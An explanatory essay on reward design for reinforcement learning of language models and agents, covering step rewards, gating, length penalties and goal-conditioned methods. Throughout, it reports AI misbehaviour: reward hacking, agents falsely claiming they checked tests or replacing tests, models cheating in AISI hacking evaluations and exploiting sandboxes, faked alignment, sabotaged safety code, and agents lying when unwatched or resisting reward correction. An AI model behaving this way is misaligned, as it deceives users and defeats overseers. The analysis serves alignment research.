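A model that maximizes the sum of its step scores can behave like the cyclist who rode in loops. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes models that repeat early steps to collect more partial credit. For a problem whose answer is 117, the paper's reward function gives 1 for 117, 0.6 for 118, a known near miss, and otherwise partial credit for steps. It subtracts 0.3 for looping and 0.5 for not giving an answer in the required form. Designers have to notice a fault before they can penalize it, and they have to work out the near miss separately for every problem. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) also warns that step rewards can lead to unnecessarily long reasoning.

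Steps are also hard to score reliably. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that step scores usually come from a learned model, which can be biased and exploited, whereas a program that checks answers is harder to exploit. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried many ways of dividing reasoning into steps and scoring them, including fixed rules and another language model as judge. None gave a useful signal for any of three model sizes on two datasets. A score that seemed plausible for algebra was also very different from one for logic.

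Written rubrics, which list criteria for judging the solution to a particular problem, have had better results. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) used them to penalize solutions that jump to a correct answer without justifying it. This reduced such jumps by 71% and led to better results than outcome rewards on four mathematics benchmarks. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* applied rubrics to individual steps and outperformed other reinforcement learning methods on six benchmarks, with less repetitive self-correction. Rubrics take work to produce, however, and the second project needed them for about 16,000 problems. PRIME, a method described in the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), needs no step labels. It derives step scores from labels for final results, much as the outcome-trained reward model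 did in 2022.

### Adding and gating

A designer who wants both correct results and good conduct has to combine the two scores. The simplest way is a weighted sum. A gated reward instead counts conduct only if the result is correct. A stricter version gives a reward only when both the result and the conduct are good.

Suppose a research agent can follow one of two policies. Policy A answers correctly 30% of the time and cites its sources properly 40% of the time. Policy B answers correctly 20% of the time but cites properly 90% of the time. For simplicity, assume that proper citation is independent of correctness under each policy. A correct answer is worth 1 and proper citation is worth 0.5.

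| Average reward | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.50 | 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.65 |
| Gate | 0.30 × (1 + 0.5 × 0.40) = 0.36 | 0.20 × (1 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.29 |
| 1 only if both are good | 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12 | 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18 |

The sum ranks policy B higher, even though it is less accurate, because citing properly is easier than being right. B wins under the sum if the weight on citation is above 0.2, but under the gate only if the weight is above about 1.67. The weight used here is between these thresholds, so the gate reverses the ranking. The strict version, like the sum, favours B, as it should if a correct answer without proper sources is worthless to the designer.

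GRPO makes the problem with sums worse. When all the answers to a hard question are wrong, their rewards differ only in conduct, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight on conduct. If four wrong answers have conduct scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the best of them has an advantage of 1.34 whether the weight is 0.5 or 0.005. In a group with two right and two wrong answers and equal conduct, a correct answer has an advantage of only 1. With a gate, all four wrong answers get 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

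Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports what happened with a sum in practice. A small language model learned to answer questions by searching a fixed collection of Wikipedia text. Its reward had five parts:

- a score from 0 to 1 for how well the answer overlapped with the correct one
- a reward for using words from the retrieved passages
- penalties for the number of searches, for repeated searches and for malformed commands

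At step 500 of training, the agent's answers exactly matched the correct ones on 26.8% of questions outside the training set. By step 1,000, its training reward had risen to about 0.50, but its exact-match accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. It was searching about once per question, and its grounding score, which measures how much its answers rely on the retrieved text, was about 88%. An agent can get those results by searching once and copying something from the first passage it finds, whether or not it answers the question. Training broke down around step 1,300, and again after Verma doubled the maximum length of the agent's output.

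In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) count it as reward hacking when optimizing a proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than a reference policy. Verma's agent fits this definition if the reference policy is the agent at step 500.

Verma's remedy was to multiply the four conduct terms by

gate = F × 1/(1 + e^(−F))

where F is the overlap score. The gate is 0 when F is 0, 0.31 when F is 0.5 and 0.73 when F is 1. Partly correct answers therefore earn some credit for conduct, while completely wrong ones earn none. If nearly every answer is completely wrong, the gate stays shut and the agent can't learn good conduct from it.

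Verma claims that the gate removes the possibility of gaining reward by getting worse at the task, but the example with policies A and B shows that it only makes this less likely. The experimental evidence is also weaker than Verma's account implies. In a later comparison, a run without the gate kept training and simply did worse than the gated one. Two evaluations of the best agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma could not reconcile them, and the gap is larger than the drop from 26.8% to 19.9%.

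Other recent work also favours gates. *H$^2$R* (2026) gives 0 for a wrong answer and between 0.6 and 1 for a correct one, depending on its steps. This reward led to 45.65% accuracy, compared with 41.30% when wrong answers could earn reduced credit for their steps and 39.13% with no gate. These percentages equal 21, 19 and 18 correct answers out of 46, so if the test had only 46 problems, the first method beat the other two by just two and three problems.

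A gated reward could lower accuracy more if conduct has a larger effect on the reward for a correct answer. If a correct answer earns between 0.6 and 1, an optimal policy must be correct at least 60% as often as the most accurate policy available, because otherwise the most accurate one would earn more. *StructReward* (2026) gives more weight to steps. Apart from a small term for format, a correct answer earns 0.25 if none of its steps match a reference solution and up to 1.11 if they all do. By the same calculation, an optimal policy need only be correct 22% as often as the most accurate one.

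StructReward's formula also has a more ordinary effect than that worst case. If a model solves a problem by a new method while its other attempts follow the reference, the new solution scores below the group's average, so GRPO discourages it. R1-Zero could discover its own ways of reasoning because its reward did not depend on how closely they matched anyone else's.

### Penalizing length

Length is the easiest property of a solution to score. R1-Zero's reward didn't depend on it, so training didn't favor short solutions, just as the maze robot's reward didn't favor fast routes when there was no penalty for time. Guo and colleagues report that even the finished R1 sometimes reasons for too long about simple questions.

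A length penalty added to the reward can make giving up the best policy. Suppose a correct answer has a reward of 1, the penalty is 0.01 per thousand tokens, and a model has a 5% chance of solving a hard problem if it writes 20,000 tokens. Trying has an average return of 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15, while giving up at once has a return of nearly 0. If the penalty applies only to correct answers, trying has an average return of 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04, so the model should still try. Discounting also reduces the return only when the answer is correct.

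Verma found that some pressure of this kind can be useful. An agent rewarded only for correct answers searched more and more without answering more questions correctly. The extra searches rarely made its answers worse, so the outcome reward did little to discourage them.

### Requiring good conduct

When agents work on a computer, reward designers have more behavior to consider. *MiRL* (Tian, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that carry out tasks, such as moving duplicate photos into a folder, by typing commands. A set of tests checks the final state of the computer. An agent may falsely claim to have checked its work, and if the work happens to be correct, the tests pass and an outcome reward reinforces the false claim.

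Tian and colleagues first looked for the agent's recurring mistakes. They ran a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 2,017 tasks and had a larger model flag the steps that made failure more likely. Eight kinds of misbehaviour accounted for 52.1% of the 12,746 flagged steps. The most common was making false claims about tests.

They then trained the agent from points just before it had misbehaved. To recreate these points, they repeated the earlier commands on a fresh system and kept only the cases where every command gave the same output as before, which left 219 starting points. The agent continued from there and received a reward of 1 if the tests passed and a second language model judged from its next five steps that it had avoided the misbehaviour, and 0 otherwise.

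Misbehaviour fell by an average of 43% to 57% across the four kinds measured, depending on the judge. The table shows how often each agent repeated two of the misbehaviours when continuing from new starting points, according to the judge used in training.

| | Before training | Outcome reward only (TMax-4B) | MiRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about tests | 26.7% | 22.5% | 8.1% |
| Printing a binary file as text | 4.1% | 21.9% | about 5% |

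False claims also fell from 29.8% to 11.7% when measured with a different judge that was not used in training. This makes it less likely that the agent had merely learned to get good scores from the first judge.

The outcome reward alone nearly eliminated one fault, the failure to produce commands that run, because an agent can't pass the tests if its commands don't run. False claims and unreadable output don't necessarily affect the result. Training on outcomes did little to reduce false claims and may have encouraged unreadable output.

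On a benchmark of 100 tasks, MiRL scored 51.8% and TMax-4B 47.4%. On a harder benchmark, they were about equal, at 21.3% and 20.6%. Adding the conduct requirement to otherwise identical training raised scores by 6.5 points on the first benchmark and 3.3 on the second. A likely reason is that an agent that really runs its tests finds more of its mistakes. Honest checking would then help the agent succeed, in addition to being something users want for its own sake.

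The requirement makes rewards rarer. Every attempt received 0 in 42.2% of MiRL's groups, compared with 27.3% for an outcome reward on the same number of tasks. Tian and colleagues used only one model and trained it once with each method, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs.

Their reward also gives every failure a 0, whether the agent admits the failure or claims success. A gate has the same limitation. If honesty matters most when the work has gone wrong, the designer needs a separate penalty for dishonesty that applies whether or not the tests pass. DeepSeek did something similar for safety, scoring helpfulness on the final summary only but harmlessness on the whole response, including the reasoning.

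### How capable agents behave in tests

Capable agents sometimes try to get results in ways the rules don't allow. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, measured this in hacking tests that require a model to find a hidden "flag" within set limits. The institute counts it as cheating if the model finds the flag through a shortcut that is banned or outside the task. Every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Across 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1%, GPT-5.6-Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%.

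CyberScoop reports that fewer than half of the models called the rule-breaking wrong when a user challenged them about it. More capable models were no more likely to cheat, and the institute's researchers suspect that the cheating comes from how developers train and align the models.

Anthropic searched the transcripts of its recent evaluations for models that had escaped their sandbox, the walled-off environment in which a test runs. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports no case in which a model broke through the boundary of its sandbox tooling to reach outside resources. Models did take advantage of mistakes in how the sandboxes were set up, but they didn't compromise any outside system. Anthropic has also built a filter that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they run, which restrains the agent without changing what it was rewarded for.

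Neither the institute's cheating rates nor Anthropic's findings show that the reward used in training caused this conduct. An outcome reward that ignores how an agent gets its result could explain it, but the agents could also have picked up such behaviour from the text they first learned to predict, or misunderstood what the rules allowed. Models from different companies differ in much more than their rewards, so comparing their cheating rates can't separate these explanations. Comparing versions of the same model trained with different rewards can isolate the reward's effect, so the rise in unreadable output under TMax's outcome reward is more direct evidence, though it concerns a minor fault and a single training run.

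## Does model-free learning remove the need for careful reward design?

R1-Zero learned to check its own work without being rewarded for checking. Results like this suggest that designers can take less care over the reward and let an agent that learns by trial and error find the means itself. Some researchers argue that a simple reward for the end is enough. Others replace the reward function with a goal. Alexander Turner, who works on AI alignment, argues that the reward isn't the trained agent's objective, so designers don't need to look for an objective that is safe to maximize. Whether any of these views is right depends on what a reward does during learning.

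### How a reward changes a policy

Policy-gradient methods are model-free methods that adjust the policy directly. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, makes this change for each action the agent has taken:

θ ← θ + α × G × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the policy's parameters, usually the weights of a neural network, and π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. Moving θ in the direction ∇ log π(a | s) makes that action more likely. α is a small step size, and G is the return that followed the action. The return scales the change, so a high return makes the action much more likely, a return of zero changes nothing, and a negative return makes the action less likely.

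Suppose the parcel robot chooses its route at the start, and the probability of the short route is 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). With θ = 0, each route has a probability of 50%. As before, the short route has a return of 0.729 and the route around the vase 0.590. If α is 1, one trip along the short route raises its probability to 59%, while one trip along the longer route would raise that route's probability to 57%. A trip along either route makes that route more likely, but the increase is slightly larger for the short one, so over many trips the policy drifts toward it.

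Most methods first subtract the average return, which leaves the advantage. The average here is 0.660, so the short route has an advantage of 0.069 and the longer one −0.069. Trips on either route now move the policy toward the short one. The average change is the same as before, but with less noise.

PPO, which is widely used, also limits the size of each change. Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation*, give its objective as the average of

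min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where A is the advantage, r is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps r within the stated range. With ε = 0.2, the objective stops rising once a good action has become 20% more likely. GRPO, which trained R1-Zero, belongs to the same family.

The vase can affect these updates only through the return. If the designer adds a penalty of 0.3 for breaking it, the return of the short route falls to 0.459 and the policy shifts away from that route. But the robot learns this only from trips on which it breaks a vase. With α = 1, reducing the probability of the short route from 50% to 5% takes about 190 deliveries on average, during which the robot breaks about 30 vases.

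### Rewarding only the end

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that abilities such as perception, planning and language arise because they help an agent maximize reward in a complex world. Their hypothesis is about what an agent will learn while it pursues almost any reward, whereas Sutton's reward hypothesis was about whether a reward can express any goal.

"Reward is Enough" uses AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi, as its main example. Its reward was 0 until the end of the game, then 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. In Go, AlphaZero discovered new openings, used surprising shapes and played safely when it was ahead, without a reward for any of these.

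But Go suits a simple reward unusually well. AlphaZero played against itself, so every game had a winner and gave the program something to learn from, even when both sides played badly. It also knew the rules and used them to search ahead, so it is a model-based agent and only weak evidence about model-free ones. Go also has no equivalent of the vase, because its rules already exclude the moves that players would object to.

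Silver and colleagues also imagine an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, quarry and shape new pebbles, or build a corporation. This makes it plausible that many different rewards would produce capable agents. But the reward depends only on the number of pebbles, so it is the same whether the agent persuades its helpers honestly or deceives them, and whether it takes the pebbles from a beach or digs up somebody's garden. Their kitchen robot, which is rewarded for cleanliness, might encourage young children to make less mess, but it could also frighten them into doing so.

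*Reward is enough* offers a hypothesis about agents' abilities and does not claim that the means they find would be acceptable. Anyone who uses it to justify a careless reward also has to assume that an agent capable of finding effective means will choose ones people like.

The agent also may not find the means at all. Silver and colleagues don't guarantee how quickly agents will learn, and they write that an agent can't learn over a long stream of experience without intermediate feedback. If the designer has to supply that feedback, the problems of rewarding progress return. OpenAI met this difficulty when it trained agents to play Dota 2, a team video game. Its reward combined many signals from the game, with weights that experts had chosen. When the researchers tried rewarding only wins and penalizing only losses, training was about ten times slower and partly stalled midway. The simple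 reward still worked to some extent, so a designer with enough computing power might accept the delay.

More computing power can help agents find unintended solutions as well as the intended one. An agent that explores well enough to reach a distant end without hints can also find ways to get the reward without reaching that end. For example, a programming agent might replace the tests with code that always reports success. The update then makes everything it did on that attempt more likely, just as if the program had worked.

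### Rewards from the world, adjusted by users

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect future agents to learn mostly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurable quantities such as profit, exam results or energy consumption. Because a single quantity wouldn't make an agent do what its user wants, they suggest using a neural network as the reward function, which would combine these quantities to suit the user's request. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user would also report how satisfied they are, and these reports would correct the combination over time, so a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of learning.

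In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) agrees that powerful AI will probably come from reinforcement learning but expects this plan to fail. An agent rewarded for steps on a wearable tracker can attach the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for the user's hours of sleep can drug the user. An agent rewarded for the user's Spanish exam results can bribe the examiner, and if the reward includes the user's satisfaction, the agent can force the user to report being satisfied.

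Byrnes considers the adjustable reward function separately. He imagines it combining 100 quantities, with feedback setting the weight of each. If every possible combination would lead a capable agent to do something terrible, a clever method of choosing among them doesn't help. He admits that the proposal is vague and that he may have misread it. His claim that every combination would have this result also isn't proven, since it rests on examples and a reasonable challenge, his offer to find the flaw in any reward function somebody writes down.

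Byrnes thinks correcting rewards by trial and error works well today, but he expects it to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, for instance by behaving well while the designers are watching. A reward that covers only the next hour would make such plans less attractive, but it would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Researchers at Google DeepMind have studied a related method called MONA.

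In a comment on his post, Byrnes predicted that AI companies would soon correct the dishonesty of OpenAI's model o3 without any new ideas. His prediction now looks optimistic if applied to models in general, because every model the UK's AI Security Institute later tested for cheating tried to cheat. Correcting rewards may be harder than he thought, even for agents that don't plan around the corrections.

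### Learning from failures

One response to problems with the reward function is to specify only the goal and have a program derive the feedback. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the policy takes a goal as input along with the state, so one policy can learn to reach many goals. The reward can be as simple as −1 for every step on which the goal isn't met.

That reward is hard to learn from if the agent never succeeds. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) solves this by treating a failed attempt as a success at a different goal. Suppose the parcel robot is meant to take a parcel to the door but leaves it by the window. The program stores the attempt twice, once with the door as the goal and once with the window. The second copy counts as a success, so the robot learns which actions take a parcel to the window. As it learns to reach more places,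 it also gets better at reaching the door.

This works because changing the goal doesn't change what the actions did to the world. It requires an off-policy method such as Q-learning, which can learn from actions that another policy chose.

The researchers first tried the method on a string of bits, each 0 or 1. Each action flips one bit, and the agent has to turn one random string into another. A deep Q-learning agent solved the task only up to 13 bits, which have 8,192 possible combinations. With relabelled failures, it solved the task up to 50 bits, which have more than a quadrillion combinations.

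Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, and lift a box into the air. The learned policies also worked on a real arm. With relabelling, the arm learned better from the simple reward than from rewards for progress, so the designer did not need to reward the means in these tasks.

The designers still influenced the means in other ways. In the pushing task, they locked the gripper's fingers so that the robot couldn't grasp the box, and it learned to push the box and sometimes roll it. For lifting, they started half of the training attempts with the box already in the gripper, because they couldn't train a policy otherwise. They later found that training worked without this hint if some of the goals were on the table. A designer can therefore rule out or suggest a method through the robot's body and starting position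 as well as through the reward.

But relabelling doesn't make an agent more careful. If the robot breaks the vase on its way to the window, the stored attempt still counts as a successful delivery to the window.

### Learning from one goal

In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) train an agent without computing a reward. They show it one example of the desired state, such as a block in the left-hand bin, and have it try to reach that state on every attempt.

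The method is contrastive reinforcement learning. Its critic, a network that judges actions, learns to recognize which states follow from which actions. For an action the agent took, it receives one state from later in the same attempt and several decoys from other attempts. It gives each candidate a score f(s, a, g), which it converts into a probability:

probability of g = exp(f(s, a, g)) / the sum of exp(f) over all the candidates

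With one real future and three decoys, the real one has a probability of 25% if all four scores are equal, and 71% if its score is 2 higher than the others. Training raises the probability of the real future, so the critic learns to give high scores to states that an action tends to lead to. The policy then learns to choose actions with a high score for the desired state.

The researchers expected this to work badly, and it might seem hopeless until the agent has reached that state. The table shows the results on their four tasks.

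| Task | Attempts by a random policy, all unsuccessful | Average attempts before the first success with one goal |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a lid on a box | 600,000 | 3,197 |
| Moving a block to another bin | 600,000 | 9,329 |
| Inserting a peg into a hole | 600,000 | 15,895 |
| Getting through a spiral maze | 400,000 | 11,724 |

The robot arm first learned to move its hand, then to nudge the object, and then to pick it up. It did better than an agent that practised on a range of easier goals chosen by people. Agents with detailed hand-written rewards hardly ever reached the goal, although the reward they collected kept rising during training. This counts against the view that designers must always reward the means. It doesn't show that detailed rewards can't work, because other researchers had solved such tasks with them.

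The agents also found different means in the block task, across training runs that differed only in the random numbers used. One robot learned to push the block against the wall of the bin and flick it across, while another learned to pick it up and gently drop it. Liu and colleagues describe this as creative, and either method is fine for a block, but the difference would matter if the object were a vase.

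### Choices that a goal leaves open

Replacing the reward with a goal doesn't remove the designer's preferences about speed. The agent in this method maximizes

(1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ × (probability of being in the goal state at time t)

When states are discrete, this is the same as a discounted reward of 1 for each step in the goal state. If the parcel robot arrives after n steps and stays at the door, it scores γⁿ. With γ = 0.9, that is 0.656 for the short route and 0.531 for the longer one. If the goal covers only the parcel, the robot scores highest by taking the short route and breaking the vase, as it does with a reward for delivery.

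Much therefore depends on what the goal describes. Andrychowicz and his co-authors defined the goal only by the object's position, within some tolerance. A goal given as a complete picture of the desired room would include an unbroken vase, but it would also require the robot's arm to end up exactly as in the picture, whether or not that matters. It would still leave out harm that the picture doesn't show or that the robot repairs before it finishes.

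Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, explain why learning from one goal explores so well. The critic represents each state s as a list of numbers, ψ(s). Under an assumption about how closely training aligns these representations, the agent in effect maximizes a discounted sum of

ψ(s) · ψ(g)

which measures how similar a state looks to the goal. At first, all states look similar to the goal. States on unsuccessful attempts gradually become less similar, so the agent moves on to places it hasn't tried. After it finds the goal, the states on the way there become more similar, and it keeps using that path.

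So there is still a reward, but the critic produces it and keeps updating it. When the researchers gave a patch of a four-room maze the same representation as the goal, the agent often made detours into it, even on attempts that reached the real goal. When they gave every state in one room the opposite of the goal's representation, the agent avoided that room during training and afterwards. This is a promising way to make an agent avoid something, but a person had to choose which room to avoid because the goal didn't specify it.

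Later work has made goal-based learning more competitive. Osman and colleagues combine contrastive learning with PPO by using the critic's scores to compute the advantages. Their method matched or beat ordinary PPO with hand-written rewards on 12 of 18 tasks. On a puzzle in which 23 agents must connect pairs of squares without crossing each other's paths, it succeeded 10.7% of the time, compared with 0.6% for PPO.

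They also tried seven reward functions and seven ways of describing the goal in two games. Performance varied far more between the rewards than between the goals, and they conclude that goals are more forgiving. This is probably right for success rates. But some of the rewards were hard to learn from because they were given only when every agent had succeeded, so the comparison mostly measures how easily an agent learns, not whether it causes any damage on the way.

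These experiments also blur the line between goals and rewards. In one task, an agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door before it can reach its destination. The "goal" is a progress score of 1, and the score combines the key's distance from the door with the agent's distance from the destination. A designer would otherwise put that kind of hint in a shaping reward. Conversely, the hand-written reward for this task and three others was little more than a goal, with 1 for arriving and −0.01 for each step and each collision with a wall.

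In a navigation task, the written description asks robots to arrive without colliding, but the algorithm receives only a distance of zero as its goal. The task's ordinary reward penalizes collisions and near misses. PPO did better than Osman and colleagues' method on this task, though they suspect this is because their method estimates values less accurately when actions are continuous.

In *Arrive and Survive*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) study agents that pursue only a goal. One of their simulated robots reached its goal and then collided with a moving obstacle. Another arrived so fast that it overshot and hit a wall, and others fell over right after arriving.

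Part of the fault lies in the learning method. When a fall or crash ends an attempt, contrastive learning takes its examples from the states before the failure and gives a short attempt as much weight as a long one. Li and colleagues correct this with the "survival mass" of an attempt that fails after L further steps:

Z = 1 − γᴸ

With γ = 0.99, Z is about 0.10 if the robot fails after 10 steps and 0.99 if it fails after 500. The uncorrected method gives both attempts a weight of 1, so it counts the short one about ten times too much. The corrected method weights each attempt by Z and also favours actions that the robot is likely to survive. With this method, the robots spent much more time at the goal on nine of twelve tasks, and at least about as much on the other three.

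The correction needs only one bit of information, whether the attempt ended in failure, but someone has to decide what counts as failure. In the maze tasks, falling over counts but touching a wall doesn't. The agent avoids failure only because failing reduces the time it can spend at the goal. If the parcel robot can carry on after breaking the vase, the method gives it no reason to avoid breaking it. The designer could end the attempt whenever a vase breaks, which would work much like a penalty.

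It is also unclear how well these methods work on longer tasks. Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026), in *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, report that contrastive learning performs poorly at long-term planning. Their alternative, which maximizes how long the agent stays at the goal, did two to eight times better on long locomotion tasks. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (2026) questions whether better exploration and larger networks will be enough, and adds a way of planning in stages. An agent without a designed reward may therefore need more planning.

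### Reward as reinforcement

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) criticizes the assumption that a trained agent wants reward. He argues that training doesn't generally produce "reward optimizers", which are agents that would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. In 2023 he added that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO.

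He argues that a reward strengthens the responses that are active in the network when the robot earns it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is responding to rubbish and bins at the time, so the reward strengthens those responses. Nothing has strengthened a tendency to seek the button. If the robot later becomes intelligent enough to understand the button, it will also understand that pressing it would change its own motives and lead it to put away less rubbish. A robot that cares about putting rubbish away therefore has a reason to leave the button alone.

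Turner concludes that a reward function is a reinforcement schedule, which determines what tendencies an agent acquires, and not a statement of how good different outcomes are. He advises designers to focus on which tendencies they are building instead of looking for an objective that would be safe to maximize.

Some learning algorithms are guaranteed to converge to an optimal policy, but only under conditions that Turner argues don't hold in the real world. The theorems typically require an agent to try everything, and a real robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself. He compares an agent that leaves some actions untried to a person who never tries a drug and so never learns to want it, however rewarding it would have been.

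This is a good answer for actions the agent never tries, since the update can't reinforce them directly, but a weaker one for faults in the reward function that the agent can find. The racing boat in CoastRunners found its lagoon without trying everything, and the parcel robot will try the short route on its first day. Policy-gradient updates increase the expected return when averaged over many attempts, so training can push a policy toward exploiting a reward function even if the policy has no representation of reward and doesn't want it.

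Turner's premise about what the agent is thinking also depends on where training starts. He writes that he hadn't analysed agents that begin as pretrained language models. Their pretraining data includes text about tests, graders and reward hacking, so they may well be attending to the grader when they earn a reward. He also mentions that training an agent on many different tasks could reinforce a concern with reward on all of them, but the skills for mazes or sonnets only on their own tasks. Both points apply to current language models, which are pretrained and then trained on many different tasks.

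### What two experiments add

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps through randomly generated levels to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent with a reward for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end.

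The reward was correct in every level, but "get the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same returns during training, as "door" and "east wall" did for the parcel robot. This supports Turner's claim that an agent doesn't simply adopt the reward function as its goal. The designer still needs to take just as much care, because they have to think about the levels as well as the reward. Putting the coin in random places in even a small share of the training levels made the mistake much less common.

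The second experiment, which Anthropic published in November 2025 as *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, used a faulty reward. The researchers gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers' aims and sabotaging code for safety research.

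The researchers then repeated the training, but told the model in its instructions that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated nearly all the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

The policy-gradient update helps explain this because, for a language model, the state s includes the instructions. Rewarding the same cheat with the same reward function therefore strengthens "cheat when the instructions allow it" in one case and "cheat although the developers wouldn't want it" in the other.

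This is some of the best evidence for Turner's view, because someone looking only at the reward function couldn't have predicted the difference. But the new instructions didn't make the model write honest code, so a developer who wants working programs still has to repair the tests.

### What selection favours

Turner also disputes the argument that training will produce agents that want reward because it selects agents for high reward. He points out that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that care about it above all else. If an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then selecting for reward selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects.

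Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) develop the selection argument in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They treat an AI's behaviour as the product of many cognitive patterns, which gain or lose influence according to the behaviour they cause. Several kinds of motivation can do well under this selection. An AI might want reward itself, want something else that good scores will help it get later, or have a collection of narrower habits that together score well. Training alone may not determine which of these an AI ends up with, so it also matters how likely each one was to begin with.

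These two positions are closer than they seem. An agent that wants reward and one that wants the goal earn the same reward, as Turner's argument requires, only while the reward and the goal coincide. Suppose a programming agent solves 60% of its tasks, and 10% of all tasks have tests that it can always cheat. An agent that tries to write working programs earns an average reward of 0.60. One that tries to pass the tests by any means earns 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64. Selection favours the second if the agent ever tries cheating. That agent need only want the tests to pass, rather than want reward in Turner's sense, but the distinction makes little difference to a user who wants working programs.

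Byrnes's objection to rewards that depend only on visible behaviour, which he calls "behaviorist" rewards, works in the same way. Suppose an honest report earns 0.5, an undetected lie earns 1, and a detected lie earns −1. If the chance of detection is c, lying earns 1 − 2c on average, which is more than honesty earns when c is below 25%. Raising c to 30% would make honesty earn more on average, but an agent that can tell when somebody is checking will do better still by lying only when nobody is. As *Reward Function Design* explains, the agent then learns that breaking the rules unnoticed is good.

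Byrnes proposes letting the reward depend partly on what is going on inside the agent. He thinks human social instincts work like this, because people can feel proud or ashamed when no one is watching. He doesn't yet have such a reward function for an AI, and training against a detector of bad thoughts could teach an agent to hide them from the detector.

Turner's view therefore changes the designer's task more than it reduces it. A designer who treats the reward as an objective asks whether they would accept the policy that maximizes it, while one who treats it as reinforcement asks which actions the agent is likely to try, what it will be responding to when it takes them, and what else was true whenever it got a reward. For the second designer, loopholes are less worrying if the agent will never try them, but a reward function without any loopholes can still teach the wrong thing, as in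 CoinRun. Both designers would want a penalty for breaking the vase, because without one the robot's early trips along the short route strengthen its tendency to take it.

Even Turner's advice about the button involves design. He says that if a robot might press the button by accident early in training, the designer should keep it out of reach until the robot can understand what pressing it would do.

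### Whether agents that plan do better

A model-based robot could avoid breaking the 30 vases, but only if the reward function penalizes breaking them. Without the penalty, an accurate model only helps it find the short route sooner.

A model-free agent has to stumble on a loophole in the reward function before training can reinforce it, whereas a planner can work one out in advance. For example, a planner rewarded for the steps a tracker counts could predict that a paint shaker would raise the count, even if it had never seen a tracker attached to one. Careful reward design therefore matters more for a capable planner, at least if it chooses plans by their predicted reward.

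Turner's argument is also less reassuring here. The extreme case is AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans perfectly to maximize its reward but could never run on a real computer. Turner accepts that AIXI would kill people and take control of its own reward, unless the reward were something like a constant. He doesn't think real agents trained by reinforcement learning will approach it. But when an agent scores each plan by its predicted reward, the designer has built reward-seeking into how it chooses, so it doesn't depend on whether training instils the habit.

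Many planning agents instead score their plans with a learned value function. Byrnes points out that training fits this function to past rewards, so it may be wrong about new kinds of plan. A bad result would normally correct it, but the correction comes too late if the plan is to copy the agent onto another computer or to edit the reward function. He compares this with people who refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts. Taking it would be rewarding, but their learned values count against it, and some people even take medicine that blocks the reward. This is wise for the person, but an agent that does the same is a problem for anyone trying to control it through its reward function.

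More training would bring the value function closer to the reward function, including its mistakes, while less training would leave the agent with whatever values it happened to pick up early on. *Reward Function Design* calls these dangers over-sculpting and under-sculpting an agent's desires. Byrnes has no general method for finding a safe point between them and offers no experiments showing how large either danger would be.

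Planning does let designers inspect a plan before the agent carries it out, which they can't do with a purely reactive policy. A person who sees that the parcel robot's planned route runs through the vase can stop the robot, even if nobody thought to include the vase in the reward. This works as long as the person can understand the plan and the agent isn't choosing its plans to get past the inspection.
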